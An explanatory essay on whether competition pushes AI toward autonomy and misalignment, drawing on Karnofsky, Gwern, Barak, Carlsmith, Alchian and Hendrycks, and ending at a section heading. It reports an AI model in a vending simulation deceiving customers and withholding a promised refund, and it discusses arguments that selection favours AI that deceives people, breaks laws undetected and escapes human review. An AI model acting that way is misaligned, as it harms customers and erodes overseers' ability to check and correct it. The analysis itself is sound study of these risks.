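# Does Competition Make AI Autonomous, and Does It Make AI Misaligned?

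## Autonomy, selection and misalignment defined

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that competition among companies, armies and other organisations favours AI systems that act on their own over systems that only advise people, regardless of how engineers train them. Some conclude only that autonomous AI will become common, while others conclude that it will also be misaligned, which loosely means that it will work against the people it should serve. The argument is older than computers, but it took roughly its present form in the early 2010s, in a dispute over whether advanced AI could stay a tool.

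The central choice comes up in ordinary business. When a retailer uses AI to handle complaints about wrong or damaged goods, the AI works out what the customer is owed. The retailer must decide whether the AI then drafts a refund for an employee to approve or pays the money itself. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a product that issues refunds itself. Amazon's earlier customer-service agents could check the status of an order but had to call in a human for a return, often with the customer on hold. The version Amazon announced in November 2026 verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. It refers the case to a person only when the refund exceeds a limit the company has approved in advance or when the case needs human judgment.

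### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out long sequences of actions toward a goal without human approval of each step. A tool AI might draft a refund and leave the decision to an employee, while an agent AI would decide on the refund and pay it. Systems can also fall between the two.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, mark off five points on such a scale by the role that remains for the user. For refunds, their roles would look something like this:

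- **Operator.** An employee handles the complaint and asks the AI for a summary or a draft when one would help.
- **Collaborator.** The employee and the AI divide the steps between them, and the employee can take over the AI's share at any time.
- **Consultant.** The AI plans and runs the case, and asks the employee about matters of preference or expertise.
- **Approver.** The AI does all the work and stops for a signature on certain refunds.
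- **Observer.** The employee watches while the AI pays.

In Amazon's product, the employee is an approver, and only for large or difficult cases. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys other scales, including some that rank agents by how well they perform tasks and others that consider the role of the agent or the user. It also notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. So predicting that autonomous AI will become common means predicting movement along the scale, such as refund limits rising from $50 to $500 and employees reviewing fewer cases.

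Most people in this debate use "agency" and "autonomy" to mean the same thing. Feng and colleagues separate them. In their sense, a program that can only run a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it works all day unsupervised. They also separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy, so developers can decide how much to give it. That seems right for one developer looking at one product, but if the argument from competition is correct, developers may not keep that freedom when their rivals choose otherwise.

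### Three things "misaligned" can mean

A refund agent has **misaligned goals** if it aims at something that neither the retailer nor its customers want. Suppose the retailer trains it to get complaints closed, and it ends up aiming at closed complaints for their own sake. It may behave well for years, because paying a refund is usually the quickest way to close a complaint, but it would wear the customer down if that were quicker. An agent's goals are hard to establish because observers see only its behaviour, and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour most of the time.

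**Misaligned conduct** means that a system deceives, cheats or breaks rules, whatever its goals are. In one simulation, the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, run a vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance after a year. BusinessDay reported that it earned more than its rivals and repeatedly deceived people. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it promised a customer $3.50 for an expired chocolate bar, never sent the money, and listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year. As far as anyone can tell, the model was pursuing the goal it had been given, but its deceit was still misaligned conduct.

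A **harmful system outcome** is a loss that people suffer through the combined effect of many AIs, even if each one does as it is told. Suppose customers start using their own agents to file refund claims because filing now takes no effort. Claims multiply, so every retailer instructs its refund agent to ask for more proof. The customers' agents supply it, but people who still write in themselves lose out when they give up on the extra forms, even though no agent has lied or disobeyed. Tool AI can have such effects too. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of route planners, which can make traffic in an area worse for everybody when each driver takes the route that looks best for that driver.

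### How AI systems get their abilities

A training method is the way a system comes by its abilities, and people in this debate mostly have a few in mind.

Text prediction is the basis of language models such as Claude and GPT. The training software gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the model's parameters (the many numbers that determine its output) to make the correct word slightly more likely. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a system that can write, translate and answer questions, even though its only training task was to continue text.

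In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more frequent. A refund agent, for example, might practise on thousands of invented complaints and earn a point for each one it resolves within company policy. The method is attractive because nobody has to show the agent how to resolve a complaint. For the same reason, the agent may learn to earn points by closing complaints in ways the designers never thought of.

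A hand-built pipeline leaves much less for a model to decide. Programmers write out the steps: look up the order, compare the item sent with the item bought, pay if they differ and the price is under $50, otherwise alert an employee. The pipeline may use a language model for one step, such as reading the complaint, but the model doesn't choose the next step.

Software can also let a language model act in repeated steps. It gives the model a task and a list of permitted actions, carries out the action named in the reply, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the task is done. This is not a training method, because the model learns nothing from it, but it can turn a model trained only to predict text into an agent of sorts. Developers now commonly train a model to predict text, train it further with reinforcement learning, and then run the finished model in a loop of this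 kind.

Much of a system's autonomy therefore comes from ordinary code outside the model. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how much they control their own operation, which increases as users give less input and developers write less of the code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from the surrounding code alone, without running the agent. Amazon's refund limit is set outside the model, so a company can raise it without retraining anything.

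### Incentive and selection

Competition could push refund agents up the scale in two ways. One is incentive, a reason for someone to build or buy a thing deliberately. For example, a manager decides that having employees approve every refund costs too much and raises the limit.

The other is selection, in which some variants spread or survive more than others because of how they perform. No one has to intend it. Suppose ten retailers set their refund limits roughly at random. Those with high limits answer faster, employ fewer people and gain customers, and after some years three of the low-limit retailers have closed. The average limit has risen even though no retailer raised its own.

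In practice the two mix, since much selection works through people's deliberate choices. The distinction still matters, because selection can favour traits that nobody meant to choose. A developer who picks whichever refund agent draws the fewest repeat complaints may get the one that solves problems best. Or the developer may get the one that is best at discouraging people from writing again, and the number alone does not show which. Selection can act at several levels:

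- **Parameter updates in training.** Each update moves the model toward whatever scored well. Calling this selection is a bit of a stretch, as there is usually one model changing gradually and no population of rivals. But behaviour that earns a high score grows more frequent and other behaviour fades, over a great many rounds.
- **A developer choosing among candidate models.** Developers train or configure several versions, test them and release one. The criteria matter a great deal here. Amazon's update includes tools for grading agents, and Wheatley reports that they help companies find the ones that force too many handoffs to humans. A company that replaces agents on that measure selects for autonomy, whether or not anyone there has an opinion about autonomy.
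- **Buyers choosing among products.** Retailers compare refund agents on price, speed and the complaints that reach head office. Sellers whose agents do badly lose the business, and their designs go with them.
- **Survival among firms or states.** A retailer with a slow refund desk may fail, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Here nobody need be choosing at all.

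A developer has considerable control over the first two levels and very little over the last. When humans choose which variants to copy based on the traits they want, selection amounts to domestication, the process by which people bred tame animals from wild ones. Selection at different levels can also favor different traits. For example, buyers may prefer a cautious agent while the retailers that survive use a reckless one. Selection at any of these levels can change which AI is common without meeting the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection.

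### Two claims

The prevalence claim is that competition will make autonomous AI common. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, a one-sentence entry, makes a mild form of this claim, that AI which acts to satisfy preferences will probably often be more commercially desirable than tool AI. The entry describes an incentive but does not estimate its size or mention selection. Stronger forms add that firms that hold back on autonomous AI will lose out to firms that do not.

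The misalignment claim is that the resulting AI will have bad goals, behave badly or lead to bad outcomes. It does not follow from the prevalence claim. If every retailer lets its AI pay refunds, and every AI pays the right sum to the right person, autonomous AI is common but nothing has gone wrong. Inferring misalignment from prevalence requires an extra assumption, or bridging premise. For example, "Agents trained to maximise profit learn to cheat customers" would be enough to predict bad behaviour. "Buyers cannot tell an honest agent from a dishonest one" would also help if dishonesty is profitable. Such premises may be true, but they need their own evidence.

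Either claim can be made in a stronger form, that it holds whatever the training method. Some writers call such a claim "architecture-independent". Suppose a law banned reinforcement learning. If the prevalence claim is independent of method, retailers would still end up with AI that pays refunds, because they could put a text-predicting model in a loop or have programmers write a longer pipeline. The methods would not all have to work equally well, as long as firms always had one that could deliver profitable autonomy at a price they would accept.

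Whether a claim about misalignment can be independent of training method depends on the sense of misalignment. A claim about system outcomes can easily be independent, since the effect of a million automated refund requests on refund policy depends on what the agents do and hardly at all on how they learned to do it. This is harder for a claim about goals, because a system gets its goals, if it has any, largely from its training. Anyone who holds that competition produces bad goals under every method has to explain how competition affects the training itself, or how it selects for bad goals among the results of every kind of training.

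### Butler and Karnofsky

The idea that machines evolve under selection goes back at least to the English writer Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. Butler proposed that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. He thought this gives machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", until humans become the inferior race. Butler signed the letter "Cellarius" and, as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, later worked it into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

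Butler's machines do not have bad goals. They are free of greed and jealousy, they depend on people for maintenance and reproduction, and they will probably treat humans as kindly as humans treat horses and dogs. Butler still called for every machine to be destroyed, because he thought people were already becoming the machines' servants. This early version of the argument therefore includes something like the prevalence claim and a bad outcome for humans, without requiring the machines to be malicious.

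The modern dispute began with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation that worked on making future AI "friendly". In a phone call and emails, which they published, Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn (2011) discussed a general AI modelled on Google Maps. It would predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes against the user's wishes and report the best action. Karnofsky (2012) made this into a public objection to the institute's work in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The part that defines tool and agent AI was reposted by a reader as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both kinds first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes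 the action.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the steps and so can leave out the execution. Almost all existing software ran as a tool or easily could, and he thought people should expect the same of general AI by default. Such a tool would have no "want" of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone. Gwern later attacked this default expectation, arguing that agents would be both more profitable and more intelligent than tools.

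Tallinn had already raised two difficulties in the emails. The first was that a trivial "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly querying the predictor and acting on its answers. Karnofsky thought this was probably right. The loop that runs a language model as an agent today works in much the same way. The second difficulty was competition. Tallinn suggested that if several groups each had such a system, they would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time it spent waiting for the next human interaction.

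Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it mattered little. He argued that a system that powerful would let its first reckless owner take control of the world within days, so a long contest among many reckless owners was unlikely. His 2012 objection added that a programmer who unleashed an agent to win a race would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people. Both replies assume that somebody wins the race outright. They do not address competition in which each advantage is small and easily copied. For example, a retailer that lets its AI pay refunds to save on staff gains a small advantage over other retailers, who can buy the same software next month.

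## The case that competition produces autonomous AI under any training method

Gwern's essay makes two arguments against expecting AI to stay a tool. The economic argument is that agents get more done than tools, so people who use agents will outcompete people who don't. The argument from intelligence is that a system which can act will also learn and reason better than one which only answers questions. Gwern puts more weight on the argument from intelligence. But the economic argument is more useful here because it would apply to an AI trained by any method, while the argument from intelligence relies mostly on reinforcement learning.

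### Results and speed

Gwern thinks most demand for AI is for getting things done rather than for advice. People who ask for directions, for example, want to be somewhere else and would prefer to get there without driving. A seller can therefore charge more for an AI that finishes the job than for one that lists the steps. Some buyers may just want advice, such as a patient choosing between two operations, but the argument requires only that many buyers prefer the finished job. Those buyers don't care how the seller trained the AI.

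Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up a larger share of the time. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm will only double the firm's speed.

Suppose that an AI needs 60 minutes for a job and a person needs 10 minutes to review the result. As the AI gets faster, the review takes up more and more of the total:

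| Speed of the AI | AI's work | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 min | 70 min | 60 min | 1.2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 6 min | 16 min | 6 min | 2.7 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 min | 10.6 min | 0.6 min | 18 times faster |

A firm that keeps the review can never get more than seven times faster than it is today, however good its AI becomes. So as AI improves, the pressure to drop review grows, even though the reviewer is no slower than before.

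These figures are for a single job, which makes the pressure look more general than it is. A retailer with thousands of complaints can hire more reviewers to work in parallel. Each customer then waits ten extra minutes for a refund, which hardly matters if the bank takes two days to process it. The eighteenfold gain matters much only where delay is expensive, as in trading, or where each step has to wait for the one before. An AI that needs a ten-minute approval at each of twenty steps spends more than three hours waiting for people. Elsewhere the cost of review is mostly the reviewer's wages, which a firm can cut by checking only a sample of cases or only the large ones, as Amazon's customers can with their refund limits.

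Gwern adds that the person in the loop can introduce errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People who approve one good suggestion after another also lose the skill to spot a bad one. A firm might then drop human review even if it cost nothing.

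### When review pays for itself

Whether a firm should keep its reviewers depends on what they prevent. Review pays when

*error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review.*

Suppose the AI makes a mistake in 1% of jobs, the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each review costs $10. If a mistake costs $1,000, a review prevents $5 of loss on average, so the firm does better without it. If a mistake costs $10,000, a review prevents $50 of loss on average, so it is worth paying for. The firm breaks even when a mistake costs $2,000.

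Better AI raises the break-even point. With an error rate of 0.1%, review pays only when a mistake costs more than $20,000. A bored reviewer who catches only a tenth of the mistakes also raises the break-even point, but by less. However, firms also tend to give better AI bigger jobs. An agent that issues refunds can lose the price of a toaster, while an agent that negotiates with suppliers can lose a year's profit. If the stakes grow faster than the error rate falls, the case for review gets stronger as AI improves. The cost of review also includes delay, and for a trading firm, ten minutes of delay may cost far more than the reviewer.

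A retailer has less reason to pay for review when other people bear most of the loss. Suppose a $10,000 mistake costs the retailer $1,000 and other people $9,000, perhaps because the agent has sent customers' bank details to a stranger. A $10 review still prevents $50 of loss on average, but only $5 of that is the retailer's, so even a prudent, well-informed retailer drops the review. Any competitor that keeps it out of decency pays $10 per job to save itself $5.

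Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the whole economy around this problem. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. The range of work AI can do therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check, and leaving work unchecked becomes "privately rational". They think this also explains why AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

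Catalini and colleagues expect good reviewers to get scarcer as well. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, and firms are automating those parts. They warn that a second AI used as the reviewer may share the first one's blind spots and so give false confidence. Their main remedy for losses that fall on outsiders is liability. If the retailer in the example had to pay the full $10,000, it would keep the review. Much in their model depends on verification staying expensive. Better logs and checking tools, which they recommend investing in, would lower its cost, so the gap they predict depends partly on what firms and governments decide to build.

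The argument from speed and cost applies to any training method, because the method matters only insofar as it affects how often the AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes. But autonomy should spread unevenly, and fastest where mistakes do little harm, where delay does a lot, or where the harm from mistakes falls on people outside the organization using the AI.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's argument from intelligence is that even a system meant only to give advice gains from being more like an agent. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which settings to use in its own training. Gwern treats each of these choices as an action, and a system that learns to make them well gets better answers from the same resources.

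A system can gain a lot by choosing its own data. Suppose it has to find where on a scale from 0 to 1 the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth. With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can choose each example, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and needs only about ten. A robot learning to grip things may not learn at all unless it can choose its own movements. Random arm movements almost never end in a successful grip, so a record of them contains almost nothing to learn from, while a robot that tries its best guess and then improves on it makes progress. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman after practising against itself.

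Most of these actions have little to do with autonomy as buyers and rivals experience it. A network can choose which words of a complaint to focus on without issuing a refund. AlphaGo played its practice games on a computer, and its makers could have sold it as an adviser to human players. A developer can let a system choose its data and computation freely during training and still require a person to approve every payment. The argument is stronger when a system can learn a job only by doing it with real people and real consequences. This may be true of a refund agent, since nobody can fully simulate how customers respond to an offer.

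YouTube's recommender falls between a system that advises and one that acts. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. According to a talk that Gwern quotes, this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The viewer still decides what to click, so the system nominally only gives advice, but its makers trained it to influence what viewers do next.

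This half of the essay depends on the training method. Gwern claims that every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem, and most of the examples use reinforcement learning somewhere. Gwern also grants that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly combines an argument that applies to any training method with one about what training does. The first is that laboratories build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. The second is that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

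### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, questioned the link between acting and intelligence. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no plans of its own. Similarly, a model trained to predict text supplies intelligence to its user, which may be a person or another program. Barak put the share of training computation spent on prediction at 99.9% for models like GPT-3.5, with the small remainder used to turn the predictor into a chatbot. Prediction takes up most of the training because stored text offers feedback at every word, whereas an agent has to act and then wait to see what happens, which is too slow to repeat trillions of times. If intelligence comes from computation, most of it will come from prediction, which doesn't involve acting.

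One reader replied, much as Tallinn had to Karnofsky, that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition gives people a reason to do it. Barak did not dispute this. He thinks agents are useful, people will build them from predictors, and humans need not always stay in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where an agent's intelligence comes from.

On that narrower question, Barak seems largely right about the models of 2023. His percentage will be lower for any developer who does more reinforcement learning. Computation is also a crude measure of what each stage of training contributes, since a short period of practice may turn a model that can describe a refund into one that can reliably make it. Gwern was impressed by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text, and came to count imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning too.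 That saves the claim about hard problems, but only by defining reinforcement learning so broadly that it includes nearly everything.

Barak's objection helps the claim that autonomy doesn't depend on the training method. If a thin layer on top of a predictor is enough to make a capable agent, then firms under competitive pressure can build agents without much reinforcement learning. Barak also thinks that, because many agents can run on the same predictor, a world of many agents with competing aims is more likely than one dominated by a single agent. This bears on Karnofsky's reply to Tallinn, because in such a world competition continues and the first reckless owner doesn't end it within days.

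### The superset proof

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can always match or beat tools. An agent can decline to act and just report what it has found, in which case it works as a tool. So where acting is useless the agent does as well as the tool, and where acting helps it does better. To put it in symbols, let *T* be the set of things a tool can do, let *A* be the larger set of things an agent can do, and let *V* be the value of the result. Since *A* contains everything in *T*,

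*max V over A ≥ max V over T.*

The mathematics is correct and doesn't depend on the training method. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while buyers have to choose among those that exist. Gwern therefore adds two conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for its experiments to be worthwhile. A retailer can perhaps tolerate a few hundred wrong refunds while its agent learns when not to act, but a hospital could not tolerate that many wrong prescriptions.

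The proof also depends on less obvious conditions. One is that the extra options add no cost, but an agent that handles money needs more testing and security than one that drafts letters, and the data that teaches it to act adds to the cost too. Another is that nobody else reacts to the extra options. When other people do react, having fewer options is sometimes an advantage. If a refund agent can pay out $5,000, fraudsters will try to talk it into doing so, while they will ignore an agent that can only write drafts.

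The proof also requires that the *V* by which the agent chooses be the *V* that the user cares about, and this condition matters more for the question of misalignment. An agent that aims at closed complaints for their own sake can also act as a tool, but it won't always do so when the retailer would want it to. The proof therefore covers only agents whose goals are close enough to their users' goals. Anyone who predicts that misaligned agents will displace tools needs another argument, such as that buyers can't see the difference until it is too late.

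The proof also doesn't show that people will drop out of the process. In practice a tool works with a person, who may know things that the AI doesn't. An agent can do the same by asking the person, so the inequality still holds, but the best policy in *A* may then be to ask often. Such a policy fits the consultant level on Feng and colleagues' scale at least as well as it fits an agent that nobody watches.

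### Armies

Gwern uses American drones to make the military version of the argument. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was turning those pilots into rubber stamps. Despite firm promises that the military would never use fully autonomous drones, by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. This account is a sketch based on press reports, and it is better evidence of how officials wrote about their weapons than of what the weapons did.

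If one army's weapons pick a target in a second and the other's wait a minute for approval, the slower army may lose the weapon before the approval arrives. Speed relative to the enemy is what matters, so each side's step toward autonomy makes review riskier for the other. Retailers are under much less pressure of this kind, because making a customer wait ten minutes for a refund does not expose them to attack.

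An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and hiring more operators won't help. The designers must then choose between a drone that decides on its own and one that abandons its mission when it loses the link. This may be the part of the case that depends least on training, since even a hand-written program that recognises the outline of a tank would let the drone carry on.

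Still, the review rule also applies to armies. A mistaken strike can kill a commander's own soldiers or start a war, so even slow and unreliable review is worth keeping. Hardly anyone would let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons just to save a few minutes. The danger is greater when the victims are civilians in another country, because an army, like the retailer with the leaked bank details, may count only part of the loss as its own.

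### Delegation inside and between firms

Organisations delegated work long before they had computers, and Ronald Coase's theory of transaction costs helps explain why. He explained much of how firms and markets are organised by the expense of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do this work at very low cost. People will use them, as they use human agents, because the agent's time is cheaper, because the agent is better at the task, or because they want to stay anonymous.

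Shahidi and colleagues make two points that strengthen the case for autonomy beyond what Gwern offers. First, people may hand over decisions to an AI that decides no better than they do, or even somewhat worse, if it saves them enough effort. Second, some tasks become worth doing only because an agent does them. Hardly anyone would write to fifty garages for a quote on a small repair, but an agent can. Reviewing the fifty letters would take longer than the repair is worth, so the task either runs without review or doesn't happen. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms first to fit agents into existing routines, then to shift people toward judgment and oversight, and finally to rebuild the routines around agents that deal with one another. By then, a person would have trouble approving each step.

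*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares agents and advisers in a formal model. In the model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers who take on projects, and the more knowledgeable become solvers who help when a worker is stuck. An autonomous AI can fill either role, while a non-autonomous AI can only help. If computing power is plentiful, total output is strictly higher with autonomous AI.

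One of their illustrations shows why. The AI can solve 42.5% of problems, and helping with a problem takes half as long as a project. An expert who can solve every problem completes one project when working alone. An AI worker gets stuck on 57.5% of its projects, so it takes up about 0.29 of the expert's time. The expert can therefore support about three and a half AI workers, and that many projects get completed. If the AI may only advise, it can't help this expert, who already knows more than it does, and some of the available computing power goes unused.

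In the model, the most knowledgeable people earn more when AI is autonomous, because it does the routine work beneath them. The least knowledgeable earn more when AI can only advise, because it then helps them without competing for their jobs. A majority of a country could therefore favour limiting autonomy, even though doing so would reduce output somewhat. The result doesn't depend on how the AI acquired its knowledge, but it depends heavily on how the AI fails. Ide and Talamàs assume that a worker who can't solve a problem either asks for help or produces nothing, and never makes a harmful mistake such as paying $5,000 to a fraudster. In terms of the review rule, they set the loss per error at zero, the assumption most favourable to autonomy.

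### Carlsmith on the incentive to build planners

A refund agent can be quite autonomous without much foresight. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) considers more advanced systems, which make and carry out plans toward objectives and understand the world well enough to see what power they could gain. He gives three reasons to expect people to build them.

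He gives the most weight to the usefulness of planning. Selling products, running experiments and winning elections all seem to require a model of cause and effect and a way to choose actions by their likely results. He adds that even prediction may benefit from planning what data to gather and which lines of thought to follow. His second reason is that planners may be the cheapest thing to build with the available techniques, even for tasks that don't need them. Similarly, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, although no buyer wants a fire. His third reason is that planning may emerge unintentionally in a system that developers have optimised hard enough for something else. Only the argument from usefulness makes no assumptions about training, since the second depends on which techniques are cheap and the third on what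 optimisation produces.

Carlsmith qualifies the argument that planning makes AI more useful. He expects a wide variety of specialised systems alongside the planners, and these may do many jobs without any broad plan. He also thinks people have often been wrong when they claimed that an AI would need the same abilities humans use for a task. One of his examples, writing complex code, looks weaker now that coding agents routinely write out a plan and follow it, but his general warning stands. Katja Grace, another researcher, doubts that pursuing goals is as useful as such arguments suggest.

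Splitting the work among several systems doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Carlsmith suggests that a firm might replace a chief executive with one system that generates plans, another that predicts their earnings, another that predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and another that divides them into tasks. Together these systems plan to increase the company's earnings, even though none of them needs to have that goal. A modular design lets people take over some of the parts, including oversight. But as the other parts get faster, the people increasingly slow down the whole system, which brings back the pressure from Amdahl's law.

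### Selection without intention

In the argument so far, somebody has always had a reason to choose autonomy. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, by the economist Armen Alchian (1950), explains how competition can make a practice common even when nobody has chosen it for good reasons. In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where travellers will be found further out, even though the travellers don't know this. Alchian argued that firms are in a similar position, because those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking.

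Asking managers why they use AI may therefore reveal little about why AI is spreading. Alchian imagined a survey in which every businessman says he doesn't adjust his workforce when wages rise. The firms that happen to use less labour would still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm would end up using less labour.

Alchian recognised limits to this kind of selection. It can only act on what people try, so if a law stops every retailer from letting AI pay refunds, there are no autonomous refund desks for it to favour. It also rewards being better than actual rivals, so a poor agent can win if its rivals are worse. And survival can be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins until the player who won the first toss loses that lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would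 still be playing. Managers who copy what long-lived firms have in common may likewise be copying firms that were just lucky. If the most admired retailers happen to use autonomous agents, imitation can spread those agents further than their merits would.

Later economists asked whether markets reliably reward accurate beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that they do among equally patient traders in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. For example, two traders might bet on the weather in a place where it rains on half of all days. Each day they stake all their wealth, dividing it between rain and no rain according to the probability they give each. One puts the probability of rain at 50% and the other at 90%. Over one wet day and one dry day, the accurate trader's wealth grows about 2.8 times relative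 to the other's, so the accurate trader soon owns nearly all of their combined wealth.

The result can fail when markets are incomplete. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this research, describes one way this happens. Overconfident investors bid up the price of an asset, and sensible investors respond by spending more now and saving less, so their share of the wealth shrinks. Selection among firms is unreliable too. When a firm's success changes the prices that all firms face, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. And a firm that pays its owners the highest expected dividends may keep too little in reserve to survive a run of bad years.

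Real markets are incomplete, meaning that firms can't bet on every future event, and this matters for AI. Suppose a careful retailer correctly believes that unreviewed refund agents will one day cause an enormous loss across the industry. In a complete market, it could bet on that event and collect when it happened. Because no such bet is available, the retailer keeps paying for reviewers, loses customers to cheaper rivals, and may go out of business before the loss occurs.

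## The case that competition also selects AI that works against people

If competition drives out retailers that review their refund agents' work, the agents left in the market will be ones that nobody reviews. Whether this harms anyone depends on what the agents do. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that the same competition also favours AI that deceives people and resists their control.

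Hendrycks, of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are right, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Some developers may build kinder AIs, but selfish ones will outcompete them. Hendrycks thinks people can predict this without knowing how engineers will build future AI, just as astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity.

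### Looser limits

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story he calls speculative. At first, companies check their AI's work carefully. After months without a correction, they stop checking and begin to give it vaguer jobs, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Most companies tell the AI not to break the law, but a few less responsible ones tell it not to get caught breaking the law. An agent with the second instruction generally does better, because it can do whatever the law-abiding agent can and can also break the law when that is useful and nobody is looking.

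This is Gwern's superset proof with crimes as the extra options, and it has the same weak point because other people react. Suppose a retailer gains $100 when its agent rejects a valid claim. If inspectors catch one such case in fifty and fine the retailer $2,000, the expected fine is $40, so cheating is profitable. If they catch one in ten, the expected fine rises to $200 and the retailer loses money by cheating. A calculating agent would then behave honestly, but only while inspectors kept catching enough cases. Customers may also avoid a retailer whose agent is known for cheating, so strict limits on the agent could help the retailer compete.

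Hendrycks imagines military commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons and a certainty of losing the war without them. If the weapons would otherwise prevent defeat, the risk looks worth taking unless losing control would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war. If both sides deploy the weapons and their risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control. But the example takes the 10% as given, so competition explains why armies would accept the risk, but not why the weapons would escape control.

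### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks begins his explanation with Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions don't involve genes, so they can also apply to languages, musical genres or car designs.

Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three. Agents will differ because buyers want different things from them. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing versions and reuse code, data and training environments. He argues that literal reproduction isn't necessary, and the simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* support that claim. Some agents will spread faster than others, as some web browsers did. Users gave up Internet Explorer for better rivals,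 and Microsoft built its successor, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, expresses the effect of selection mathematically. If successors keep the trait unchanged,

*change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w,*

where *z* measures the trait and *w* is the number of successors each member leaves. The covariance, *Cov(w, z)*, is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. Suppose 10 of 100 refund agents mislead customers. Each honest agent leaves one successor and each misleading agent leaves 1.2, because it saves its owner money. In the next round 12 of 102 agents mislead customers, or 11.8%. After twelve rounds about half do, and after twenty-five about nine in ten. Twelve rounds take twelve years if retailers replace their agents annually. They might take minutes if AIs design their own successors, and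 so Hendrycks expects AI to evolve much faster than animals.

But if customers complain so much that each misleading agent leaves only 0.8 successors, the same equation shows misleading agents' share falling below 1% after twelve rounds. Lewontin's conditions imply that traits which help an agent spread will tend to become common, but they don't determine whether those traits include deception or honesty.

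### Selfishness without a motive

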